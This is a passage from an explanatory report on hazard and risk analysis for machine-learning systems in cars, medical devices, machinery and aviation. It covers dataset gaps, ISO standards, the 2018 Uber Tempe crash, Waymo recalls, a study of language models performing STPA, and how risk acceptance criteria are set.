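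Buying an existing dataset might not solve the problem. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes one with more than 17,000 images, all from indoor settings such as hospitals. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* that wheelchairs differ widely in shape and propulsion, but earlier datasets record only that one is present. Their own dataset distinguishes manual from powered chairs and records lighting, viewpoint and how much of the chair is hidden. However, it is intended only for evaluation and, with 467 images in 192 groups, is too small to fill the gap in training data.

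Traced back this far, the collision leads to a data requirement that a supplier could work from:

- The training and test sets both contain manual and powered wheelchairs, with people who propel themselves and people whom somebody else pushes.
- Both sets cover front, side and rear views by day and night, at every distance from which the car may have to brake, including people partly hidden by parked cars.
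- Annotators draw one box around the person and the chair, choose the class "pedestrian" and record the wheelchair as an attribute.
- No person appears in both sets.
- The test set contains approaches to at least 299 different wheelchair users.

The number of wheelchair users needed in the test set depends on what the team wants to show. If the detector dangerously missed 1% of wheelchair users, the probability that it would find all 299 in the test set would be $0.99^{299}$, just under 5%. Finding all 299 would therefore show, at 95% confidence, that the true rate of dangerous misses is below 1%, provided that the test set represents the people the car will meet. Thousands of frames of the same ten people would not show this. Because the labels record wheelchair use, the team can calculate the result for wheelchair users separately.

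### Is a flaw in the data a hazard?

Under the definitions used in the car industry, a hazard arises from what the vehicle does. The missing images are therefore a cause, several steps removed from the hazard, rather than a hazard themselves. ISO's August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 follows this usage and leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle standards.

The distinction between a gap in the dataset and a hazard matters when a team rates risk. The gap has no severity of its own, because it might hardly matter for a lorry that drives only on motorways but could be deadly in a city bus. A severity rating attached to the dataset would mislead another project that reused the images. A team that listed both the gap and the resulting collision as hazards could also count the same risk twice.

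Calling a data gap a "latent hazard" is useful in practice because it puts the gap on the hazard list, so somebody is assigned to deal with it before training begins. Engineers who treat the gap only as a cause may not look for it until a test fails, and a test set with the same gap won't reveal it. ISO/PAS 8800 achieves much the same by requiring a separate analysis of the data, so a team that follows it can keep the stricter definition, in which a gap is a cause and not a hazard, and still look for gaps early.

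How a company responds to a gap in its training data, such as a lack of images of wheelchair users, can depend on whether it calls the gap a fault or an insufficiency. ISO's 2019 annex warns that training can introduce "systematic faults" and refers developers to ISO 26262's rules for qualifying software tools. A company that follows only this advice might qualify its annotation software and still have no images of wheelchair users. A company that treats the gap only as a performance insufficiency might measure the miss rate and add images but keep the collection plan that omitted wheelchair users, so its next dataset would have the same gap.

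## Hazards and harms in medicine, machinery and aviation

Engineers outside the car industry rarely use the term SOTIF, but they also face the problem that a learned component can work as designed and still hurt somebody. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes this problem for safety-critical fields in general. The causes it gives are also found in cars, such as training examples that never completely specify what the component should do.

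The path from a missed detection to an injury differs greatly between sectors. A car that fails to detect a truck may hit it within seconds, while a missed tumour may harm the patient years later, after several people have made decisions based on the scan.

### Hazard, hazardous situation and harm in medicine

Manufacturers of medical devices, including software that is itself a device, manage risk under ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). A hazard is again a potential source of harm, but harm here includes damage to property or the environment as well as to people's health. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. With an X-ray machine, for example, the radiation is the hazard, a patient in the beam for too long is in a hazardous situation, and a burn is the harm. The hazardous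 situation roughly corresponds to the hazardous event in the car standards.

With software, it is harder to say which cause of a harm is the hazard. The Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy, gives the example of a bug that makes a program display the wrong medication, which harms a patient. The bug, the wrong display and the wrong medication all fit ISO's definition of a hazard. One solution is to use "hazard" only for the last cause before the hazardous situation, which here would be the wrong medication. Without a convention like this, a team could list the same risk three times.

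ISO's definition of a hazard does not mention malfunctions. Manufacturers can therefore use the same process for a program that crashes and for one that runs correctly but performs too poorly. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk and must show that the benefits of the intended use outweigh the remaining risk. The standard does not cover the clinician's decision whether to use the device on a particular patient.

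BSI and the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, published guidance on applying ISO 14971 risk management to medical devices that use machine learning (BSI, *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence*, 2023). The guidance warns that manufacturers often predict risks from experience with similar devices, which may not exist for a new machine-learning device. It also lists health inequity among the risks to consider.

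In June 2026, ISO (2026) published its guidance, ISO/TS 24971-2. According to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), the guidance contains a 15-row table that links hazards to sequences of events, hazardous situations, harms and possible remedies. Some rows concern data quality, overfitting and bias, which the car standards would treat as causes. Another concerns overtrust, or people relying too much on an output. In the final draft, ISO (2026) recommended that the team include people who know the clinical workflow and can judge what the model's results mean in practice.

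The new guidance excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF considers this boundary unclear, because a manufacturer could restrict a language model to choosing between fixed categories, so that it works like an ordinary classifier. NSF also finds that the guidance lists problems such as sample size and changes in the data over time but does not explain how to set limits for them.

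### A classifier that misses a tumour

Suppose a hospital uses a learned classifier to mark suspicious areas on breast scans, and a radiologist makes the final decision. The chain could look like this:

| Link | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The classifier marks nothing on a scan that shows a tumour |
| Sequence of events | The radiologist relies on the missing mark and reports the scan as normal |
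| Hazardous situation | The patient has an untreated tumour and believes she is healthy |
| Harm | The tumour spreads before anyone finds it |

The probability of harm is the product of four factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{tumour}) \times P(\text{classifier misses it}) \times P(\text{radiologist misses it}) \times P(\text{delay makes it worse})$$

Each factor after the first assumes that the previous events have happened. The following figures are invented. Of 10,000 women, 60 have a tumour, and the classifier misses six of them. A radiologist working without the classifier would find four of those six, but one who trusts it finds only two. If the delay makes the outcome worse in half of the missed cases, the probability of harm is

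$$0.006 \times 0.10 \times \tfrac{4}{6} \times 0.5 = 0.0002$$

or two women in 10,000. If the radiologist paid no attention to the missing marks, it would be one. The classifier's own miss rate is the same in both cases.

The classifier also helps the radiologist find tumours. Suppose the radiologist alone would miss six of the other 54 tumours, but misses only one when the classifier marks them. The hospital then misses five tumours in total with the classifier, instead of eight without it. A benefit-risk analysis would favour the classifier, although the radiologist misses two women's tumours because of it. The hospital might avoid these two misses by having the radiologist examine each scan before seeing the marks.

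An average can hide differences between groups of patients. Suppose 20% of the tumours are in women from a group with few images in the training data. The classifier misses 18% of the tumours in this group and 8% of the others, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. In a hospital where the group accounts for 60% of tumours, the same classifier misses 14%. The National Academies describe this as a frequent problem when developers train an imaging system on data from a university hospital and another hospital uses it for a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people in rural areas.

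The later factors can also differ between groups. If women in the affected group wait longer for their next scan, a missed tumour has more time to spread. The manufacturer therefore has to estimate the whole chain from error to harm for each group, not just the classifier's miss rate.

### A robot that supports patients during a scan

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* analyses MammoBot, a two-armed robot that researchers in York are developing to support patients who lack the strength to hold the position that breast X-rays require. Staff cannot hold these patients because of the radiation. Thermal sensors track the patient's posture, and force sensors in the robot's wrists control how hard it pushes. Many robots that work near people can stop when they touch someone, but MammoBot has to keep holding the patient.

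The team first described a scanning session as eight steps, from starting the system to releasing the patient. Radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with relevant disabilities contributed. The team then applied Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), a version of HAZOP for computer systems. SHARD uses five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. "Commission" means doing something without a valid reason, and "value" means a wrong measurement, setting or force. Finally, the team used STPA to look for unsafe actions by the radiographer and the patient.

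Problems at the start of a session were mostly technical, such as a wrong configuration. Later problems more often involved the timing or order of actions. A radiographer might accept the patient's posture before the patient is still, or trigger the X-ray without checking that the patient has stayed in position. A patient might move during positioning, or try to leave before the robot's arms have returned to a safe position. Many of these hazards can arise even when every part of the robot is working.

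The team tightened all 19 of its original requirements and added eight new ones. For example:

| Original requirement | Requirement after the analysis |
|---|---|
| Respond to the radiographer's commands in less than a second | Carry out a command only once the safety conditions hold; the time limit applies from then on |
| Help the patient hold the required posture to within 5 mm | Do so only after the posture has been stable for a minimum time, and pause if it becomes unstable |
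| Detect fatigue or discomfort with sensors | The radiographer also confirms the patient's wellbeing before each exposure and major movement |
| None | Lock the X-ray until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms |
| None | After a fault or interruption, move the arms to a safe posture with low force and low rigidity |

Some of these requirements could create new hazards. Waiting for a stable posture makes a tired patient hold an uncomfortable position for longer. Lowering the arms' force and rigidity after a fault reduces the risk of crushing, but could leave a patient without the support she needs while staff are still away from the machine. The requirement does not specify how much support must remain. The team would therefore have to repeat the analysis with the new requirements. The team regards the requirements as a basis for further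 testing, since the study used a model of the workflow and expert judgement, not observations of a robot in clinical use.

The team rated hazards as high, medium or low, with a fourth level, "annoyance", for delays, frustration and mild anxiety. The team acknowledges that this is too narrow, because repeated small upsets can lead to serious distress, and a robot can also violate a patient's privacy or dignity. Such harm can also have physical consequences. A woman who finds the session humiliating might skip her next screening, and a tumour could then go undetected.

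### Machines that learn within limits

Machinery designers normally assess risk under the standard ISO 12100. The technical report ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021) explains how to include machine learning in that assessment when the machine is designed to act within specific limits. The report does not apply to machines designed to learn beyond such limits, which can have unpredictable effects. It also excludes learned components in safety systems, such as a sensor that stops a machine when somebody comes too close.

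ISO gives the example of a packaging robot that learns how best to load items of different sizes onto a pallet without exceeding a fixed size or weight. ISO considers this learning harmless because the limits are set in advance and the learning adds no new hazard. Setting limits in advance also makes the analysis much simpler. If a separate, conventional controller limits a robot arm's speed and reach, the team can assess the most dangerous movement within those limits without knowing what the robot will learn.

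This works only if the limits cover every way the machine could cause harm. A pallet could meet the size and weight limits and still be stacked so badly that it falls on a worker. The designers would then also need a stability limit, or a fence that keeps people away.

European law covers the safety systems that the ISO report leaves out. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive, which has no specific rules on machine learning. The regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. The same applies to such systems built into a machine. The manufacturer of a machine-learning system that detects people and stops a robot therefore cannot rely on its own assessment alone.

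Under the regulation, the risk assessment must include hazards from the foreseeable evolution of the machine's behaviour. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The system must also record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep this data for a year.

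It is debatable whether a detector counts as "self-evolving" if its weights never change after training, but the answer makes little difference to the hazard analysis. A fixed detector that fails to recognise a kneeling worker is as dangerous as one that has gradually learned to ignore kneeling workers, although the second also requires monitoring for changes.

### Functional hazard assessment in aviation

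In aviation, engineers start with a functional hazard assessment. They list the functions of an aircraft or system and consider what would happen if each one stopped working or worked wrongly in each phase of flight, and whether the crew would notice. They rate the effect on a scale from "no safety effect" through "minor", "major" and "hazardous" to "catastrophic", taking account of injuries, deaths, lost safety margins and extra work for the crew. A more severe rating requires the failure to be less likely and the development to be more rigorous.

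For a learned system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, part of the assessment could look like this:

| What goes wrong | What the crew knows | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| The system gives no advice | A warning light shows that it is off | The crew has more work and a smaller safety margin |
| The system gives no advice | Nothing indicates a problem | The aircraft collide |
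| The system advises a climb when the aircraft should descend | The advice looks normal | The crew flies towards the other aircraft |

As with a car that fails to brake, the cause matters only later, when engineers have to show that the failure is rare enough. The 2025 paper *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* argues that aviation's usual certification, which relies on written requirements, does not suit systems that developers build from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a counterpart called learning assurance.

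*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) sets out steps for deriving the operational design domain of a learned component in a collision-avoidance system. Developers describe how people will use the system and the conditions in which it will operate, which EASA calls the operational domain. They then divide the system's task into functions and assign some of these to the learned component. From all this, they derive the component's operational design domain. EASA uses this term for the component, while the car industry usually uses it for the whole driving system.

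The division into functions connects the hazard assessment to this domain. If wrong advice could be catastrophic and the network chooses the manoeuvre, engineers have to specify the altitudes, closing speeds and climb rates at which the network must choose correctly. The training and test data then have to cover those ranges. If the domain includes only encounters with one other aircraft, but the system will also operate where two might approach at once, the developers can extend the domain and collect more data, or have another part of the system handle those encounters.

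The system also needs to recognise when it has left the domain. The National Academies warn that a learned component used for this will make errors too. They recommend training this component on examples of all the ways the system could leave its domain, and having an independent team collect the test data.

EASA (2026) requires a clear link between the evidence about a learned system and the aviation safety assessment. Its March 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. A proposed new issue of the guidance, open for comment until 12 August 2026, adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, where the human user may be elsewhere or absent (EASA, 2026).

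### How the sectors differ

| Sector | What counts as harm | Who may be able to avert it | Does the analysis cover poor performance without a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Injury or damage to health | The driver or other road users, often within seconds | Yes, under a separate standard, ISO 21448 |
| Medicine | Damage to health, property or the environment | Clinicians and sometimes the patient, over minutes or years | Yes, in the same process as faults |
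| Machinery | Injury or damage to health | The operator or a nearby worker, if there is time | Yes in the general risk assessment, but ISO's machine-learning report excludes safety systems |
| Aviation | Injury and death, but also lost safety margins and extra crew workload | Pilots and air traffic controllers | Yes, through the assessment of functions and evidence of performance within the declared domain |

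Fields differ in what they count as harm, and this affects when a team has to act. A collision-avoidance system that repeatedly distracts pilots can receive a "minor" or "major" rating even if nobody is hurt. In the car industry, a similar distraction matters only if it could contribute to an injury. Medicine has the broadest formal definition of harm, but the mammography study found that this definition does not settle how to treat a loss of dignity.

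More time does not necessarily make harm easier to avert. A driver with only seconds to react can often see the truck that the car has missed, while a radiologist with minutes to examine a scan may see no reason to look again if the classifier flags nothing. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and expects developers to show that the person's role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. For the tumour classifier, this would mean measuring how many tumours radiologists miss with the classifier in use.

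Even when the analysis covers poor performance, a learned component may not perform well enough. The National Academies conclude that current components fall short of safety-critical standards because their training gives too little weight to rare events. They recommend setting a separate accuracy target for each scenario, with lower error rates where the harm would be worse. A medical manufacturer could likewise set separate targets for different groups of patients, so that good results for the majority cannot make up for missed tumours in a smaller group.

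## What the analysis misses

Analysts can check that they applied every guide word to every behaviour they listed, but this check cannot reveal behaviours they failed to list. Accidents and recalls are better evidence of omissions, because investigators can compare what happened with what the designers had planned for.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found no mechanical defect that could explain the crash. The self-driving system reported no sensor or system failure either. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. What followed was this:

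| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way; the software plans to steer round her |
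| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software registers an emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alert sounds |

The car hit her at 63 km/h.

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects in its class. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It gave objects in the class "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. Each time it reclassified a woman who was walking across the road, it therefore treated her as a new object with no history of movement.

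The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency, since the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Discarding the earlier positions was a specification insufficiency, because the software was designed to do this. The design also gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's final report, the software could still predict a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. The gap in the specification was therefore most dangerous when classification was also poor. The *Vehicle Automation Report* slightly overstates this gap when it concludes that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

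Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact. At that point the software still classified the object ahead as a bicycle and predicted that it would stay in the next lane.

A second later the software registered the emergency, and other parts of the specification took effect. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the system to hold back braking for one second in an emergency, without alerting the operator. If braking within the limits could no longer prevent a collision, the car would only slow down gradually. Uber relied on the operator to step in, but she had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. Volvo's emergency braking was off because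 its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands.

Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, removed the one-second delay and let braking build up four times as fast. With the last two changes alone, braking from the moment of the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 37 km/h. Uber also ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software and reported that this version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That version also contained other changes, so the result does not show which changes would have saved her.

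Any team using guide words would have listed "no braking for a pedestrian". The causes were harder to find, but several were in written rules. An analyst who applied the guide word "unstable" to the object's class would have had to ask what the path prediction does each time the class changes. A diagram of who controls what would have shown that the operator was the only backup in an emergency and received no signal when one began.

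The analyst would also have had to think of people who cross between junctions. In June 2018, the city counted 66 people walking in one day on about 150 metres of this road, which has no pavement, although a musical event nearby probably raised the number. Only tests, not reading the rules, could have shown how badly the classifier would cope with a person pushing a bicycle at night. All of this is easier to see afterwards, and ISO's first SOTIF document was still ten months away.

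### Recalls of working software

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has since reported several similar gaps to NHTSA. One concerns school buses, which drivers must stop for while the red lights flash and the stop arm is out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filled in, the company's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on while the arm was still out.

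Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. An August 2025 software release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

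STPA suits this case well. Analysts would list "moves off while the stop arm is out" as an unsafe control action and then look for causes. One plausible cause is a wrong prediction that the car is in the way. But the priority feature had existed before August without causing this behaviour, so analysts of the older release might have dismissed the conflict as theoretical. They would have had to reopen the analysis when the prediction software changed, even if the rules about buses stayed the same.

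Waymo finished installing its fix on 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, one of its cars in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while children were boarding. These are preliminary findings from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car behaved as in the autumn incidents, but the cause was different. Analysts using a control diagram that included the assistant would have considered the possibility of a wrong answer.

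In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the agency said most of the reported incidents happened after the fix. This does not prove the fix was useless, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and nearly a year has passed since. Incidents per school day would be more informative.

In another recall, the car detected the hazard correctly but responded too weakly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Applying the guide word "less" would identify this behaviour, provided that floods were on the list of situations. Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from fast roads at times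 and places where flooding was likely.

Another problem with lists is that a car may still mishandle a condition that appears on them. ISO's 2019 list of triggering conditions already included construction sites, yet Waymo's cars could drive at speed into construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or they failed to recognise the zone. The Washington Times (2026) reported that seven Waymo cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco area on a single day in May.

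Waymo started updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways nine days later, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November because some had entered closed freeway lanes. The other recall that day concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

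A list of hazards can include every heading and still miss the cases that matter. The heading "construction site" doesn't specify how the cones are placed, whether the closed lane looks empty, or what the car does when avoiding one hazard takes it towards another. A team that breaks the heading down further will find more cases, but it has no obvious point to stop.

### Comparing methods and teams

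The review of 51 SOTIF papers by Patel and colleagues compares methods by describing what each is good for and what makes it difficult. STPA, for instance, needs people who can model control structures, and Bayesian networks need a lot of data. The review does not count the hazards that each method finds in the same system, nor does it identify a method that reliably leaves out fewer hazards than the others, which would give teams a simple basis for choosing.

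Patel and colleagues list the lack of unified criteria for evaluating SOTIF measures as one of the main research gaps. Without such criteria, two companies can both report a thorough analysis and mean different things. Several of the methods had been tried only once, often in simulation. One study of critical situations relied on a database of German accidents, which may not represent traffic elsewhere. The review describes unknown scenarios as a continuing challenge and warns that methods that rely on expert knowledge give variable results.

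The length of a hazard list is a poor way to compare analyses, because one team may write "fails to brake" once while another writes it separately for cars, lorries and cyclists. To compare them properly, somebody has to match the entries and then check which hazards only one team found. For example, only one of the two analyses of needless hard braking described earlier included injuries to the car's own passengers.

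The overlap between two independent teams can also give a rough estimate of what both have missed. Biologists use the method to count wild animals, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects reviewers have overlooked. If the teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ hazards, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The estimated total is 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about ten are missing.

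This estimate is reliable only if the teams are independent and every hazard is equally easy to find. Two teams of engineers who learned from the same standards will tend to list the same obvious hazards, which raises $m$ and lowers the estimate. If there were another 40 hazards that neither team would think of, the estimate would still be 60. A large overlap may therefore only mean that both teams miss the same hazards, although a small one is good evidence that the list is incomplete.

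### Language models as hazard analysts

Language models allow an analysis to be repeated many times with little effort. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool in which a model carries out STPA and ordinary software checks the result. The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. The software creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must either fill each slot or explain why it does not apply.

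Five models from different companies analyzed an emergency-braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. Given the same instructions and settings, Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system and GPT-4o listed 45. The table's slots do not prevent this difference, because each model chooses the controllers and commands itself. A model that draws a coarse diagram produces a short table, even though every slot is filled.

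Counts of unsafe actions were much more similar across repeated runs with the same model, usually varying by no more than 12% for four of the models. That consistency is useful, but a model that leaves out the same controller in every run can also produce consistent counts.

One of the tool's safeguards could hide an omission. When DeepSeek-V3 returned eight incomplete answers, the tool recorded those slots as not applicable. An engineer can discover this from the tool's log, but someone who reads only the table might think the model had considered those cases and ruled them out.

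The model may also invent content. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 21 rules for it, such as not making up safety standards and stating how confident it is in each entry. They then tested it with 20 requests designed to provoke problems such as false citations, skipped types of unsafe action and overconfidence. With the rules, the average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. However, the score combines eight kinds of problem and does not show how often a finished analysis contains an invented hazard.

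Tetteh and colleagues also ran the tool on its own design. They had written eight further rules for running such a tool safely, such as logging every request, and they tested whether the models' output would cover them. Two strong models together covered all eight, and a weaker pair covered three. However, the test only searched the output for keywords, and a longer description of the same tool raised the score from three to eight. Stricter instructions seemed to improve coverage in an early run, but Tetteh and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when they repeated it with fixed settings. The weaker pair then did best, covering six of the eight, when it had no such instructions.

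No safety engineers analysed the same systems, so the study doesn't show how many hazards the models missed or made up. Other trials have a similar gap. Nobody has reviewed the entries in the ammonia-plant study, and the SAFARI result described earlier concerns ratings of controllability, not the search for hazards. Patel and colleagues mention a study in which models with structured prompts wrote relevant safety goals, but people still had to catch inaccuracies.

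The five models were also far from the best available by late 2026, so their results are weak evidence of what current ones can do. A fair test of a newer model would give it and several expert teams the same unfamiliar system, then have other experts judge every entry without knowing who wrote it. Famous accidents would make poor test cases, because a model that identifies the hazards behind the Tempe crash may have read the NTSB's report during training.

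Several models are not automatically independent teams either, because they learn from much of the same text. Their agreement is also hard to measure. Tetteh and colleagues first compared entries by their identifiers and found no agreement, because the models had named the same controllers differently. Comparing words worked better, but for hazards and unsafe actions it still showed far less agreement than comparing meaning did. The gap was 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of entry.

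### Searching for what nobody listed

Because a desk analysis will not find everything, ISO 21448 has developers keep looking for unknown hazardous scenarios both before release and once cars are in operation. They can collect such scenarios on the road. Uber's test operators, for example, could mark unusual events, such as a stopped school bus, on a tablet. Real traffic contains things no analyst would invent, but dangerous events are rare, and somebody has to notice them in the recordings.

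Simulation is faster. In a random search, a program draws the speeds, positions and weather from chosen ranges, runs the scenario and records any crash. Most runs are uneventful, so developers often guide the search. A genetic algorithm keeps the scenarios that came closest to a crash, combines and slightly changes them, and runs the new versions. Patel and colleagues describe one such method that evolves several populations of scenarios. They also describe fault injection, in which developers insert errors into what the car perceives and watch how it behaves.

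Each approach can miss hazards. If the simulated pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, no number of runs will reproduce the Tempe crash. A guided search depends on how developers measure danger. If they score scenarios by how close the car comes to another road user, passing a school bus will count as safe when no child is in the road. Fault injection can test only the errors someone chose to insert, and experts have to judge how large to make them.

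A clean record on the road is limited in a similar way. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Uber car struck something in only two. It hit a bent bollard in one and, after the operator had taken over, a parked car in the other. Nothing in this record suggested that the car would fail to brake for a pedestrian. The number of accident-free kilometres needed to support a given claim is a question of sample size, but even a large sample is evidence only about the software and roads that produced it. The school-bus behaviour appeared with a new release, so driving with earlier releases could not have revealed it.

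Statisticians do have a way to estimate how much a search has not yet seen. Suppose that engineers sort $N$ unusual events into types, and that $N_1$ of these types have occurred exactly once. The probability that the next event belongs to a new type is then approximately

$$P(\text{new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

If 60 types of event have each occurred once among 2,000 events, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 3% of future events will be of a kind nobody has recorded. A team can use this figure to decide whether more searching is worthwhile. It does not measure how dangerous the new types would be, and it no longer holds when the cars move to a city with different roads. It also depends on how finely the engineers divide the types, since one team might record "roadworks" as a single type while another splits it into 30.

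### Can a list be good enough?

Some engineers think lists of scenarios can never make a car safe on open roads. New kinds of vehicle appear, people behave in ways nobody predicted, and familiar conditions combine in too many ways to write down. The experts in Becker and colleagues' highway study also doubted that a list could be complete. The recalls support this view, and the school-bus case shows how a software update can make a harmless scenario dangerous.

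Supporters of the analysis accept that the list will be incomplete but argue that a structured analysis, followed by monitoring and quick corrections, can make the remaining risk small enough. ISO 21448 takes this approach, since ruling out unreasonable risk does not require a complete list. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known school-bus event within about a week of the new software's wide release. Later on the day of the flood, the company restricted where its cars could drive. Supporters can also compare the cars with human drivers. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus.

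Monitoring works when the first events do no harm, as with the school buses, but Uber's first event of its kind killed somebody. The engineers also have to understand the event and correct the right thing. Waymo took about six weeks from the first school-bus event to start installing its fix. In the meantime, media reports prompted the regulator to investigate, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Cars were still passing school buses after the fix, and closed freeway lanes led to a second recall within months.

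The sceptics are right to doubt that the analysis is complete, and no evidence from road use contradicts them. Monitoring is a reasonable defence against behaviour that will probably cause many near misses before it hurts anyone. But for behaviour that could kill someone the first time it occurs, a team needs protection that does not depend on having listed the scenario.

Some requirements protect against situations that nobody has listed. A car that predicts where an object is going from its measured movement, whatever its class, does not need an entry for people who push bicycles across the road. This usually causes more false alarms, which is why Uber had delayed emergency braking. After removing the delay, Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result may not hold on faster roads. A rule never to move while a school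 bus has its stop arm out would also cover many unlisted situations, but it would fail if the car or a remote assistant did not recognise the arm.

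## From the list of hazards to limits on the model's errors

A list of hazards does not tell the developers of a detector how good it has to be. "The car brakes for nothing and the vehicle behind hits it" describes a danger, but developers need to know how often the detector may report a vehicle that is not there. Engineers work this out in steps. With invented figures, the steps for needless braking could look like this:

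| Step | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Behaviour of the whole car and the harm it could do | The car brakes for nothing, and the vehicle behind could hit it |
| Acceptance criterion | Risk from the whole car | Needless braking causes at most one crash in 2 million km |
| Performance target | Errors of one component | The detector makes the car brake for nothing at most once in 100,000 km |
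| Safety requirement | What the component's developers must deliver and test | The detector reports a non-existent vehicle in five frames in a row at most once in 100,000 km, in any weather the car may drive in |

ISO 21448 also uses the term "validation target" for the value that engineers use to argue that the car meets the acceptance criterion, such as 300,000 km of test driving without needless braking. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, note that the standard uses "performance target" without defining it, so two companies may mean different things by it.

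### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 lists four principles on which a team can base its acceptance criterion:

- At least as good as existing systems, known by the French abbreviations GAMAB and GAME. The new system's risk must not be significantly higher than that of comparable systems already in use.
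- As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The team keeps reducing the risk until a further reduction would demand an unreasonable sacrifice.
- Positive risk balance. On average, using the system makes driving safer than it would be with a human driver.
- Minimal endogenous mortality. The added risk must be small compared with the natural death rate of the age group that has the lowest one.

ISO suggested ALARP in 2019 for new technologies that have no established good practice yet. It leaves the team to judge what is reasonable, whereas a positive risk balance gives a number to meet. Werling and colleagues set out such a calculation in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, a function for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. For each level of injury, the system has to satisfy

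$$k_s \cdot \lambda_{\text{system}} < \lambda_{\text{human}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of injuries per hour of driving and $k_s$ is a safety factor greater than 1. As an illustration, suppose manual driving causes 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours, or $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour in total. With a safety factor of 2, the system would have to stay below one severe or fatal injury in about 13 million hours.

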